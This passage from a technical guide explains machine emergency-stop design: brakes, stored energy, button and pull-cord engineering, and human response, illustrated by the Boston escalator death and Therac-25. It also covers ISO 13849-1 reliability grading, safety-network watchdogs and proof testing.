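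The drive first stops the load. The controls then close the brake while the motor is still holding the load, and remove the motor's power only after the brake has gripped. If the power went off first and the brake took 0.1 seconds to close, the load would drop about 5 centimetres, enough to crush a hand. IEC 61800-5-2 includes a function called safe brake control for operating an external brake safely.

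The brake inside a motor is often only a holding brake, designed to keep a stationary load in place. Beckhoff's *Holding brake* states that the company's brakes are rated for more than ten million switching cycles but are unsuitable for regularly stopping a moving load, because nothing monitors their wear. Wear or oil can weaken a brake until the load slips. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, therefore states that category 1 is preferable for operational and emergency stops if the risk assessment permits it. In a category 1 stop, the motor brings the load to rest and the brake only has to hold it there.

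DGUV matches the protection to how far a person can get under the load:

- If the load is parked in a safe position during the work, a single holding brake is enough.
- If only someone's arms can get under it for a short time, the machine should also test the brake automatically.
- If people have to stand under it during production, a second brake or a mechanical counterweight can provide a backup.
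- For maintenance, workers should prop up the load or lock it mechanically, unless the machine has a suitable safe brake or clamping device.

In the automatic test, the motor pushes against the closed brake with 1.3 times the load's torque. DGUV calls for this test at least every eight hours or once per shift. A machine with two brakes can test each one separately with a torque equal to the load's. A damaged brake could fail during the test, so SEW-EURODRIVE's *Functional description of the static brake test* requires everyone to stay out of the danger zone.

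A brake can pass the test and still take longer to stop a moving load than it used to. Part of its force cancels the load's weight, and only the rest slows the load. Suppose a new brake can hold twice the load. Ignoring the inertia of the motor and gears, it stops a load descending at 2 m/s in about 0.2 metres. If wear reduces its force to 1.3 times the load's weight, it just passes the test but needs almost 0.7 metres. DGUV also warns about the difference between static and moving tests, but expects the stop to become only slightly longer. The increase can be large, as here, if the load is moving fast and the brake started with plenty of reserve.

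### Energy that remains after the power goes off

A spinning flywheel, like gravity, can move a machine without power. A press flywheel with a moment of inertia of 20 kg m², turning at 600 revolutions per minute, stores about 39 kilojoules, enough to lift a one-tonne load 4 metres. Turning off the motor leaves almost all of that energy in the wheel. Many presses therefore have a clutch that disconnects the flywheel from the ram and a brake that stops the ram. The flywheel can then go on turning without closing the press, but nobody should work on it until it has stopped.

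If a valve releases the compressed air from a cylinder that holds up a load, the load may fall, as Leuze warns for vertical axes without brakes. Trapping the air keeps the load up, but the cylinder may jump when a fitter clears a jam. A mechanical brake can hold the load while the air escapes. On a hydraulic cylinder, a non-return valve can trap the oil that supports the load, but the oil stays under pressure, so workers still need to support the load before they open the circuit.

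Springs can hold energy for years, which is useful in a hoist's brake, but a spring in a jammed clamp can injure the person who frees it. The designer should therefore decide for each store of energy whether the stop must release it, contain it or use it. The regulation allows some circuits to stay connected after workers isolate the machine, for example to hold parts, but requires special steps to protect the operator.

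### When a hard stop throws the load

A motor's fastest stop may be too fast for the load. Suppose the example load is a box on a belt, and friction can slow the box at no more than 3.9 m/s². If the belt brakes at 5 m/s², the box slides about 11 centimetres. A box three times as tall as it is deep begins to tip at about 3.3 m/s². At 3 m/s², neither box would slide or tip, but the stopping distance would increase from 0.6 to 0.87 metres. The designer could accept the longer distance, or add sides to the belt and keep the faster stop.

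For lifts and other machines that carry people between fixed landings, the regulation published on EUR-Lex requires that stopping not cause harmful deceleration, whatever the load. The same braking force slows a nearly empty lift car more sharply than a full one, so the nearly empty car is the case to check. When a machine has several motors, stopping each as fast as possible can cause a collision. If a saw blade stopped before the feed did, the feed would push the wood into a stationary blade. The regulation therefore requires tool and feed movements to stay coordinated during a stop, even an accidental one.

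### Choosing the stop and measuring the result

The designer can choose the stop in this order:

1. List the conditions in which someone might press the button, including the highest speed, the lightest and heaviest loads, and any load in the air.
2. Calculate how far the machine would travel if the power went off immediately. If it stops soon enough and nothing falls or flies off, choose category 0.
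3. If it coasts too far, compare a category 1 stop with a category 0 stop that uses a mechanical brake. The brake must be suitable for stopping the load from full speed.
4. Set the deceleration low enough for the load, the gripper and any passengers.
5. Repeat the calculation for a drive that doesn't brake and for one that accelerates. If a timer would leave too long a distance, use a ramp monitor. If that isn't enough, add a mechanical brake.
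6. Secure everything that gravity, pressure or a spring could still move.

Calculations depend on assumptions about friction and response times, so engineers also need to measure the stop on the finished machine. The measurement should start when someone operates the button or safeguard and end when the hazardous movement stops. Starting it when the drive receives the command would leave out the delay in the controls. A separate sensor on the moving part is better than the drive's speed reading, which could be wrong because of a fault in the drive.

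Engineers should measure the stopping time with the machine running at full speed and carrying the load that takes longest to stop, and repeat the measurement, perhaps ten times. The longest time matters more than the average, and they should add an allowance for brake wear. The result helps determine how far from the danger a light curtain must be placed. Some machines, such as presses, also have to meet a fixed limit on stopping time.

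As a final test, engineers should simulate a braking failure, with everyone clear of the machine, and check that the timer or monitor removes the power. For vertical axes, DGUV asks for a similar test of the response to a faulty brake when the machine enters service, with a written record. Engineers should measure the stopping time again after any change to the load, speed, brake or drive settings, and at regular intervals in between. If the stopping time has increased without any such change, the brake is probably wearing out.

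## Placing the stop control and counting on a person to use it

Even the best-designed emergency stop does nothing until a person finds the control, reaches it and decides to use it.

### How the button works

IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (IEC 60947-5-5, 2026), which replaces a 1997 edition, sets out the detailed requirements for electrical stop buttons. The button must be red on a yellow background so that people can recognise it on a machine they have never used.

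The button's contacts stay closed while the machine is allowed to run. Pressing the button opens them, and the loss of current is the stop signal. A cut wire has the same effect, so the circuit is fail-safe against that fault.

A short circuit can weld the contacts together, and a spring may be too weak to separate them. The contacts must therefore have "direct opening action", which means that pressing the button forces them apart through rigid parts. This does not help if the contact block comes loose behind the panel, because the button then moves without touching the contacts. Some manufacturers add an extra contact that opens when the block comes off.

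Once someone presses the button, a mechanical latch holds it in until someone turns it, pulls it or uses a key. A 2025 draft of the standard also describes a trigger mechanism, which latches the button at exactly the point where the contacts produce the stop signal. Without this mechanism, a glancing blow might open the contacts for a moment and let the button spring back. The standard covers only devices with a mechanical latch, which excludes stop buttons on a touchscreen.

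People also press stop buttons by accident, by leaning on them or catching them with a trolley. ISO describes a "protective shroud", usually a raised collar, that makes this less likely. The collar has to leave room for the palm of a hand, since a frightened person will probably slap the button rather than press it with a finger.

### Pull-cords along conveyors

On a 60-metre conveyor with a button every 20 metres, a worker may be 10 metres from the nearest one, which takes about six seconds to reach at a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If a pull-cord runs along the belt instead, the worker can reach it from anywhere beside the belt, even with one arm caught.

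The cord runs from a switch through a row of supports, and pulling it at any point opens the switch's contacts. The IEC draft requires manufacturers to state the cord's maximum length, its correct tension and the distance between supports, and to recommend straight runs.

The spacing of a pull cord's supports affects how far a pull moves the cord at the switch. If the supports are 3 metres apart, pulling the cord 20 centimetres sideways at the midpoint moves it only about 27 millimetres at the switch. With supports 6 metres apart, the same pull moves it 13 millimetres. If the cord has more slack than this movement can take up, the pull does nothing. Heat alone can produce slack, as a 50-metre steel cord grows by about 18 millimetres when it warms by 30°C. A well-designed switch therefore keeps the cord under spring tension and also opens, stopping the line, if the cord breaks or goes slack.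 This may stop the line unnecessarily on a hot day, but it keeps people from relying on a cord that no longer works.

### How much of the line one button should stop

ISO defines the span of control as the predetermined section of the machinery that a stop device controls. For a single machine, this is usually the whole machine, but on a line of linked machines the designer has to decide which section each device controls.

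Suppose a filling machine's outlet belt feeds a conveyor, and a packer's sleeve gets caught where the two meet. If the nearest button stops only the conveyor, the outlet belt keeps pulling the sleeve. The colleague who pressed the button may take several seconds to realise that the belt is still running, and then has to look for another button.

Making every button stop the whole factory would solve this problem but create others. Each press would halt people and processes unrelated to the accident, and some of those processes may be hazardous to interrupt. Workers would learn that pressing the button is expensive and might hesitate. After the stop, someone would have to check every machine in the building before restarting, under considerable pressure to hurry.

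Third, people may not be able to tell what a button stops. If two identical buttons are side by side, one for the conveyor and one for the robot, a person in a hurry will press whichever is closer. Labels help those who have time to read them, but it is safer to make each button stop both machines.

A designer can work out the spans from the places where people stand:

1. For each place, list the hazards that a person there could see, hear or be caught by.
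2. Make the nearest button stop all of them.
3. Where two sections meet, make the buttons on both sides stop the machinery that moves material across the boundary.
4. Check that the machines still running can cope with the stopped section.
5. Put the remaining boundaries where people can see them, such as at a wall, a fence or a gap between machines.

If these steps produce several overlapping spans, one larger span is probably better. Each stop will lose more production, but people can press a button without thinking about which one it is.

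### Portable controls and buttons that do nothing

A technician who programs a robot often carries a control panel with its own emergency stop button. The same panel may be plugged into several robots in turn. Unplugging it would normally break the stop circuit and halt the robot, so the robot needs a way to keep running without it. The unplugged panel's button no longer works, but it is still red on a yellow background like a working emergency stop. Someone who runs to it in an emergency will lose time they needed to stop the robot.

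A wireless panel has the same problem whenever it is switched off, out of range or paired with another machine. While the panel is in use, the machine can check for a regular signal from it and stop if the signal doesn't arrive, as the Siemens humanoid did when engineers interrupted its link. This protects people if the connection is lost, but it also means that a flat battery or a steel pillar can stop the machine. It doesn't solve the problem of a panel left on a bench after its owner has signed out.

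The traditional remedy is to lock unused panels in a cupboard, but this fails if someone forgets. The 2026 edition of IEC's standard adds requirements for illuminated buttons, including a colour change that shows whether the button is active. Typically, the button is translucent and looks red when lit and grey when unlit.

If the lamp stays on after such a button has lost its connection, people will rely on a control that doesn't work. This is worse than the lamp burning out on a working button, which may make people lose time going to another one. The light should therefore depend on confirmation from the machine, not just on the panel's battery. Even then, bright sunlight can make a lit button look dark, and a visitor may not know what grey means.

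Someone resetting a machine from a wireless panel may be round a corner, unable to see whether anyone is inside the machine. ISO has a separate clause for this problem. It makes sense to require a second reset at the machine itself, where someone can look inside.

### Whether a person can press in time

If a bystander needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and reach the button, a robot arm moving at 2 m/s travels 3 metres before the stop command goes out. The table also includes the stopping distance from the earlier braking example, in which the controls take 0.1 seconds to respond and the drive slows the load at 5 m/s².

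| Situation | Time before the command | Travel before the command | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate switch sends the command | Almost none | Almost none | 0.6 m |
| Button within reach | 1.5 s | 3 m | 3.6 m |
| Button four metres away | 4 s | 8 m | 8.6 m |
| Button within reach, arm moving at 0.25 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.38 m | 0.41 m |

Better brakes would hardly help the bystander, because the arm travels 3 of the 3.6 metres before the brakes receive a command. Slowing the arm helps a great deal. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the speed in the last row is the upper limit for the "reduced speed" function in ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot applications.

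When a machine is running at full speed, the stop button will rarely prevent the first blow. But if the machine is crushing a person or winding in their clothes, someone may still save their life by pressing the button, even after ten seconds.

### The death at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his neck. Over the next 22 minutes more than a dozen people passed him, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which cites the Boston Globe and NBC Boston. Two of them briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the emergency stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. La Opinión's *Hombre murió atrapado en una escalera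 mecánica en Boston* (2026) reports that McCluskey died on 9 March after ten days in a coma.

This was the easiest kind of stop to carry out, because the button was marked, anyone could press it without permission, and there were minutes rather than seconds to do it. The transit authority, the MBTA, said afterwards that anyone can stop an escalator with the red button at either end. Its staff did not notice the accident in time either. The inspector on duty had started at 4:45 and was working through the tasks for opening the station.

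Other people in the area have pressed the button. On 31 July a woman's clothing got caught in the same escalator, and another rider stopped it, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). She escaped with a hand injury. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) adds that the rider was just ahead of her. In June, passers-by stopped another escalator after it caught someone's loose clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

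Three incidents are too few to show how often people press the stop button. Both successful stops happened after the February death, and the July one happened after the video had been in the news, so some riders may have been thinking of the button. Still, the comparison suggests that position matters. The July rider was standing on the escalator, close to the button, whereas the people who passed McCluskey, as Perez notes, were on the parallel staircase.

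### Why people don't press, and why they press needlessly

Perez cites research by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who found from security camera footage that at least one bystander intervenes in nine out of ten public conflicts, so general indifference poorly explains what happened at Davis station. But a fight is easy to recognise, and separating two people requires no knowledge of any device. The two riders who pulled at McCluskey were willing to help, at least for a moment, but they apparently did not think of the button.

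Training does not guarantee a response either. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing and try again when the aircraft comes in too fast, too high or out of line. They do so in only about 3% of these "unstable approaches", according to Flight Safety Foundation figures that Perez also cites, even though they know the rule and have the controls in their hands. Presumably most such landings end well, which teaches pilots that carrying on is fine. Going around also uses time and fuel, and they may have to explain themselves. A machine operator who has seen a hundred small jams clear on their own has similar reasons not to press the stop.

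Together, the two findings suggest that a designer should not assume a person near an emergency stop will press it, though neither measures how often people use emergency stops.

Anyone can also press an escalator's stop button without cause, and the sudden halt can injure other riders. A lid with an alarm over the button would deter pranks, but it would also add a step for a person in a panic and suggest that the button is off limits. Making the escalator stop more gently reduces the harm from a needless press without making the button harder to use in an emergency. A sign saying that anyone may press the button in an emergency would also help, since the law punishes misuse and a cautious passer-by may wonder what counts as misuse.

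### Controls that act when the person does not

If the operator might collapse or freeze, the designer can make the machine run only while the operator keeps doing something. On a train with a dead-man's handle, the driver has to hold down a spring-loaded handle or pedal. Letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes.

This works well if the driver falls away from the control, but a pedal detects only force. On 31 January 2003 a passenger train overturned on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing the driver and six passengers. NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the final report of a railway safety investigation, and a separate Special Commission report both cover the accident. The accepted explanation is that the driver had a heart attack and the weight of his legs kept the pedal down. The curve had a limit of 60 km/h, and the train entered it at about 117 km/h. A guard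 on board, the human backup, also had an emergency brake but did not apply it in time.

A vigilance device checks for changes in the driver's input instead of a steady force. If the driver has not touched the controls for a while, a light or buzzer comes on, and the driver has to press a button within a set time or the brakes come on. An unconscious driver can't do this, whatever their weight. But if the device waits 30 seconds before giving a warning and then allows 10 seconds for an answer, a train at 117 km/h travels 1.3 kilometres before braking starts. A shorter interval would catch a collapse sooner but interrupt the driver more often, and drivers can learn to answer the buzzer without paying attention to it. For a dangerous curve, equipment that monitors the train's speed and applies the brakes automatically is a better safeguard, because it works regardless of why the driver failed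 to slow down.

Robot technicians use a third solution, the three-position enabling switch. They sometimes have to stand inside the fence while the arm moves, with the control panel in one hand. The switch works like this:

- **Released:** the robot can't move.
- **Squeezed halfway:** the robot may move if the technician also gives a movement command.
- **Squeezed fully:** the robot stops.

The switch has a third position because a startled person may clench their hand instead of opening it. After a full squeeze, the switch must not permit movement again as it passes back through the middle position, or the robot could start just as the technician relaxes their grip. The halfway position also makes the switch harder to tape down than a simple button, though people find ways to disable safeguards.

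IBF Solutions lists the default reliability that ISO 10218-2:2025 requires for these functions. The enabling switch, which triggers a protective stop, must reach performance level d, while the emergency stop needs only level c, one grade lower. The requirement is higher for the enabling switch because the technician beside the arm relies on it as a main safeguard, while the emergency stop is a backup. The switch protects only people whose danger its holder notices, so a second technician in the cell needs their own switch.

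### When the emergency stop becomes the off switch

Operators also press the emergency stop when there is no emergency, because it is the quickest way to halt the machine for lunch. IBF Solutions explains that, to discourage this, the 2025 editions of ISO 10218 require a safety function for a normal stop, so that the robot stops safely at the end of a shift, for example without dropping its load. European law already required a control for normal stopping, and the new standards align robots with that requirement. The 2025 editions have been harmonised standards under the outgoing Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026.

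Using an emergency stop for routine stops can wear the machine and make restarting awkward, because it may brake harder than necessary or leave the work half finished. If workers press the button ten times a day, their colleagues stop treating this as a sign that someone may be hurt, and they get used to releasing the button without looking. Some workers may also come to rely on the emergency stop instead of locking the machine out before they reach into it.

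Using the emergency stop every day also has benefits. Workers know where it is and don't hesitate to press it, and they soon notice if it is broken. A scheduled test and a short drill would provide both benefits without the bad habits. Operators will switch to the normal stop for daily use only if it is just as easy to reach, which it isn't if they have to go through three menus to find it.

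## Showing that the stop will work when it is needed

An emergency stop can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because the machine runs normally until somebody presses the button. Engineers therefore have to estimate how often the stop will fail, design it so that most faults show up early, and test for the rest.

They treat the stop as a chain. On the packing line, the button's contacts detect the press, a safety controller decides what to switch off, and two contactors cut the power to the motor. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) divides safety functions in general into the same steps of detection, processing and switching. Every link has to work, and the links have to fit together. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues point out in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (2025) that any signal one link sends to demand a stop must trigger the next link. If a gate switch signals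 danger by closing a contact, but the controller reacts only when a contact opens, the machine will keep running even though neither part is broken.

### Random, systematic and common-cause faults

A random fault occurs when a part breaks at an unpredictable time, for example when a contactor's contacts weld together. Records of thousands of contactors nevertheless show how often this happens. The usual remedy is a second channel, such as a second contactor in series with the first, so that either one can cut the power.

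The second channel is of limited use if the first can fail unnoticed, because the machine then relies on one contactor to stop it until that one welds too. Safety contactors therefore have a small auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main contacts so that it can't close while any of them is welded shut. After each stop, the controller checks that the auxiliary contacts on both contactors have closed, and blocks the next start if either hasn't. It can also compare the signals from the button's two contacts, and send short test pulses through the wires to find short circuits.

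A systematic fault comes from a mistake in the design, manufacture or instructions, so it can affect every machine of the same type. If a programmer overlooks a case, two controllers running the same program will both mishandle it. Engineers can reduce this risk through diversity, which means using two different designs for the same job. DGUV considers diversity very useful in practice, but warns that two programs on one processor generally do not protect against a failure of that processor.

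In a common-cause fault, a single event disables both channels, as the flood disabled the generators at Fukushima. DGUV gives the example of two standard controllers that fail together when the supply voltage rises too high. Surge protection will help in that case, but buying the controllers from different makers may not.

### How ISO grades a stop function

ISO explains how to grade a safety function in ISO 13849-1, its standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. The current edition dates from 2023. The grade is the performance level, from a to e, and engineers determine it as follows:

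1. Set the required level. This depends on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. For an emergency stop, ISO 13850 sets a minimum of level c.
2. Choose an architecture category, which describes how the function copes with faults.
3. Estimate the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel, counting only failures that would prevent the stop.
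4. Estimate the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. ISO calls coverage low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%.
5. Score the protection against common-cause faults. Designs with two channels or automatic tests need at least 65 out of 100 points, which they earn through measures such as separating the cables.
6. Use these values to find the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, from ISO's chart or by calculation.
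7. Read off the performance level, and check that the design also meets the requirements for software and systematic faults.

| Category | Design | Effect of a single fault | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel with suitable parts | The stop can fail | b |
| 1 | One channel with well-tried parts | The stop can fail, but less often | c |
| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | The stop can fail between tests | d |
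| 3 | Usually two channels, with tests that detect some faults | The stop still works | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels, with tests that detect nearly all faults | The stop still works, even if an earlier fault went undetected | e |

A mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years means that about one in 100 such channels will fail dangerously each year, not that each channel will last 100 years. For parts that wear out, engineers take the number of switching cycles after which 10% have failed dangerously and divide it by a tenth of the number of cycles per year. A contactor that reaches this point after a million cycles and switches 100,000 times a year has a mean time of 100 years. But it will reach a million cycles after ten years, and someone must then replace it to keep the performance level. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but after that point wear makes failures more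 frequent. ISO is preparing a third part of the standard with more flexible formulas, but these rely on the same assumption, and users must check that it holds.

For a single channel without tests, the PFH is simply one divided by the mean time in hours. One hundred years is 876,000 hours, which gives a PFH of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶, or level c. The standard normally counts no channel as better than 100 years, so a design of this kind can't reach level d, however good its parts are. (The limit for category 4 is 2,500 years.)

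The table shows the range for each level. The last column assumes 10,000 machines running all year, or 8,760 hours each.

| Performance level | PFH | Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per year in 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | 876–8,760 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 263–876 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 88–263 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 9–88 |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | Fewer than 9 |

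The IEC has standards on the same subject as ISO's, and their grades are called safety integrity levels (SILs). Machine builders can use either ISO 13849-1 or the IEC's machinery standard, IEC 62061, and can combine parts graded under either one. The IEC's general standard, IEC 61508, also has a SIL 4, which machinery doesn't use.

An emergency stop must meet at least level c, which is not very demanding. At the weak end of that level, a stop function has about a 40% chance of failing dangerously over 20 years of continuous operation. Committees can accept this for a backup because the main safeguard, such as a gate or light curtain, often has to meet a higher level.

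The level also applies to the whole chain. Hauke and colleagues reproduce a rule for when engineers know each part's level but not its PFH. Under this rule, three parts of level c in a row make a chain of level b, which is too low for an emergency stop.

### Adding up the Siemens chain

If the PFH of each part is known, engineers can add the values together. Ding and colleagues cite the results for the Siemens emergency stop that they compared with their humanoid's. It consists of a button, a safety controller with its input and output modules, and two contactors:

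| Part of the chain | PFH under ISO 13849-1 | PFH under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: button | 0.906 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.119 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation: controller and modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Under ISO's method, the total is less than a tenth of the limit for level e. The controller and its modules account for about two-thirds of it, so even a button that never failed would lower the total by only 12%.

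The two methods' values for the same contactors differ by a factor of five, and their values for the button differ even more, in the opposite direction. This is partly because ISO's simplified method caps the mean time at 2,500 years, so the button's value is the lowest the method can produce, however rarely a button fails. The IEC calculation assumes that 10% of failures have a common cause. Both totals reach the highest grade used for machinery, level e and SIL 3, but the gap between them suggests that a PFH is much better for telling grades apart than for ranking products within a grade.

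Adding the values also errs slightly on the unsafe side. Strictly speaking, when one two-channel part feeds another, the second should read and compare both outputs of the first. Hauke and colleagues explain that many devices already do this internally, and that the standard leaves the remaining error out to keep the work manageable.

Because the PFHs of all the parts are added together, the humanoid's certified parts do little on their own to make its stop reliable. If its balancing software failed to stop it safely once in 100,000 hours, a PFH of 10⁻⁵, the whole chain would be at level a. The light curtain and controller would add less than a tenth of a percent to the total PFH.

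### When a failed stop injures someone

At a PFH of 10⁻⁷, the boundary between levels d and e, 10,000 machines running continuously have about nine dangerous failures of the stop function per year. Such a failure can injure someone only if the stop is needed before the failure is discovered.

How often that happens depends on the number of emergencies and on how long failures stay hidden. Suppose each machine has one real emergency every ten years, and only a yearly test reveals a failed stop. A failure then stays hidden for six months on average, during which the machine has about a 5% chance of an emergency. Across the 10,000 machines, someone will press a stop button that doesn't work roughly once every two years. With a monthly test, that would happen about once every 27 years.

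If the machines were at the weak end of level c instead, a yearly test would leave about 13 such cases a year, and a monthly test about one. More frequent testing can make up for a good part of the difference between a modest stop function and a very good one. But the calculation assumes that the test finds every failure and that emergencies and failures are unrelated. The second assumption is wrong if a fire causes the emergency and also burns through the stop cable, unless the machine stops when it loses the signal.

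### Sending a stop command over an untrusted network

Ordinary network equipment can lose, delay, repeat or garble a message, and wireless links do so regularly. Certifying every router and antenna would be impractical, so engineers treat the network as a "black channel", about which they assume nothing, and put the protection into the devices at both ends. Ding and colleagues used PROFIsafe, a protocol of this type, for the humanoid. In simplified form, such a protocol works like this:

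1. The sender transmits a message at short intervals, even when nothing has changed. The message contains the state of the stop function, a sequence number and a checksum calculated from the contents.
2. The receiver recalculates the checksum. If the result doesn't match, the message was garbled on the way.
3. The receiver checks the sequence number, which shows whether a message is missing or an old one has arrived again. Without the number, a delayed "run" message could cancel a stop.
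4. Each valid new message restarts a timer, the watchdog. If the timer runs out, the machine stops.

In effect, the sender keeps renewing the machine's permission to run. The stop doesn't depend on any particular message getting through, because the machine also stops when no messages arrive. The automatic air brake works on the same principle, with air pressure in place of messages.

The checksum is very effective against accidental errors. If it has 32 bits, a randomly garbled message has about a one in four billion chance of passing. The checksum doesn't protect against someone who forges a message and calculates a matching checksum. ISO 13849-1 provides no specific measures against attacks.

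A longer watchdog time means fewer stops caused by brief interference, but it also lets the machine travel further before it reacts to a broken link. At the humanoid's limit of 192 milliseconds, a load moving at 2 m/s would travel 38 centimetres before the stop began. Ding and colleagues could keep the limit this low because the robot stayed within range of a single wireless access point. A robot moving around a large hall would have to switch between access points, and each switch could interrupt the messages for longer.

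In their trials, the researchers interrupted the humanoid's link by switching off the access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable and halting the safety controller. These trials covered only the path to the robot. The robot's own computer could still receive a correct stop command and fail to act on it.

A watchdog can also fail together with the device it monitors. If the monitoring program runs on the same processor as the control program, both may freeze together. For category 2, DGUV therefore normally requires the part that evaluates the test results to be outside the channel it tests, for example as a separate watchdog.

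### What the numbers left out at Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the 1980s. It treated patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the target into position. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose. The previous model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks and protective circuits that guarded against this independently of the computer. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software for this protection.

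Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, traced the accidents they could explain to two programming errors:

- In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. If she finished within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software missed the correction. This injured two patients, both of whom died.
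- In Yakima, Washington, the program used a one-byte variable to record whether it still had to check the turntable's position. Instead of setting the variable to a fixed value, it added one on every pass. On every 256th pass, the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

The first patient in Tyler received roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose in less than a second, so nobody could have pressed an emergency stop in time.

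AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983. It considered hardware failures but left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had made them rare. It still estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode, at four in a billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It changed how the machine read the switches and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but the programming errors remained.

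A failure rate describes parts that break at random, but both errors in the Therac-25 were in its program, which did the same thing every time the conditions occurred. A second computer running the same program would have made the same mistakes. The Therac-20 shared the Tyler error, but its hardware protection shut the machine down, so the error went unnoticed and hurt nobody. AECL eventually added hardware to the Therac-25 that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

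Hauke and colleagues make the same point about modern machine controls, arguing that even the best failure figures are of little use if engineers have neglected the basics. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 therefore adds non-numerical requirements. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), engineers must plan how they will manage functional safety and review the specification before they start the design. They must also analyse the finished function and test it in operation, whatever its category. The software rules become stricter as the required level rises, but none are specific to AI.

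One important rule is to keep safety software separate from other software. Ordinary software must not be able to overwrite safety-related values, and Hauke and colleagues rule out any logic in which either a safety signal or an ordinary signal is enough to permit a dangerous movement. This makes a change to ordinary software, such as a box counter, less likely to disable the stop.

These measures reduce the number of mistakes, but nobody can say by how much. A product with level e therefore comes with a calculated failure rate for its hardware and evidence that its makers followed a careful process for everything else. ISO is also revising the companion standard on validation, ISO 13849-2. DIN's *Sicherheit von Maschinen* (2026) contains the draft in German and English, and ISO has closed the vote on it.

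### Faults that stay hidden until a test

Automatic tests find a short circuit in a cable within moments, but they can't find a jammed button, because only a press shows whether the contacts will open. A hydraulic valve can also stick if it stays in one position for a long time, because fine dirt collects in the gap around its moving part. The seals on pneumatic valves may swell. Hauke and colleagues recommend a return spring with plenty of spare force, and switching the valve at intervals of, say, less than eight hours.

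The 2023 edition of the standard takes account of how often checks happen. DGUV notes that if the controller can compare two signals only when somebody uses the device, the comparison may count as 99% coverage only with use at least once a month. If the device is used less than once a year, the comparison may count as zero. An emergency stop button with two monitored contacts can therefore be rated as having no diagnostic coverage because it is so rarely pressed.

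ISO 13849-1 is also an awkward fit for emergency stops because it covers only safety functions that are needed more than once a year. For rarer ones, it refers engineers to IEC 61508, which uses the probability that the function fails when someone needs it. That probability depends directly on the time between tests. Many emergency stops are probably needed in a real emergency less than once a year, so the test interval deserves as much attention as the PFH.

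In a two-channel system, the controller can also clear a fault that nobody has repaired. Suppose two gates share a pair of wires to the controller, and one contact in the first gate's switch is stuck. When someone opens that gate, only one channel changes and the controller reports a fault. If someone then opens and closes the second gate, both channels change correctly and a simple controller clears the fault. The machine can then start again with the contact still stuck. Giving each gate its own inputs avoids this.

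A proof test is a periodic test intended to find the faults that automatic tests miss. Pressing the button and watching the machine stop is not enough for a two-channel system, because it shows only that at least one channel works. A thorough test would include these steps, with everyone clear of the machine:

1. Press each button separately while the machine is running. Check that everything in its span of control stops, and measure how long this takes.
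2. Give a start command while the button is latched, then release the button. Nothing should move until there is a new start command.
3. Disconnect one channel at a time. The machine should stop, and it should not start again until someone has repaired the fault.
4. Disconnect the feedback from each contactor while the machine is stopped. The controller should block the next start.
5. Interrupt the network link, then the electricity, and then any air or hydraulic pressure. The machine should reach its safe state each time.
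6. Compare the software version and safety settings with the approved ones.
7. Remove every temporary connection, restore the original wiring and press the button once more.

Step 3 matters because a machine with one dead channel still stops, but only until the other channel fails too. Step 6 can catch an unauthorised change, but not a mistake in the approved version. Step 7 is needed because testing can itself disable a safeguard, much as the railway workers in New Zealand did when they left the brake cocks closed. If a technician bridges a contact for a test and forgets to remove the wire, the machine is less safe than before, even though the test has been signed off in the log.

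## Stopping robots that share space with people

A fence protects people by keeping them away from the robot, so it hinders work that requires them to come close. On the packing line, someone may have to straighten a box on a half-built pallet every few minutes. With a fence, the worker has to open the gate, stop the arm, close the gate and restart the arm each time. Alternatively, the worker can walk up to the arm while sensors and controls slow it, stop it or limit how hard it can push.

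The current robot standard, ISO 10218, permits this. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that a robot cell doesn't need guards, fences or cages as long as something else protects people, such as a scanner, a light curtain or the robot's own safety functions. She led the international group responsible for the standard and works for Universal Robots, which makes robots for this kind of use.

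### Why ISO speaks of collaborative applications

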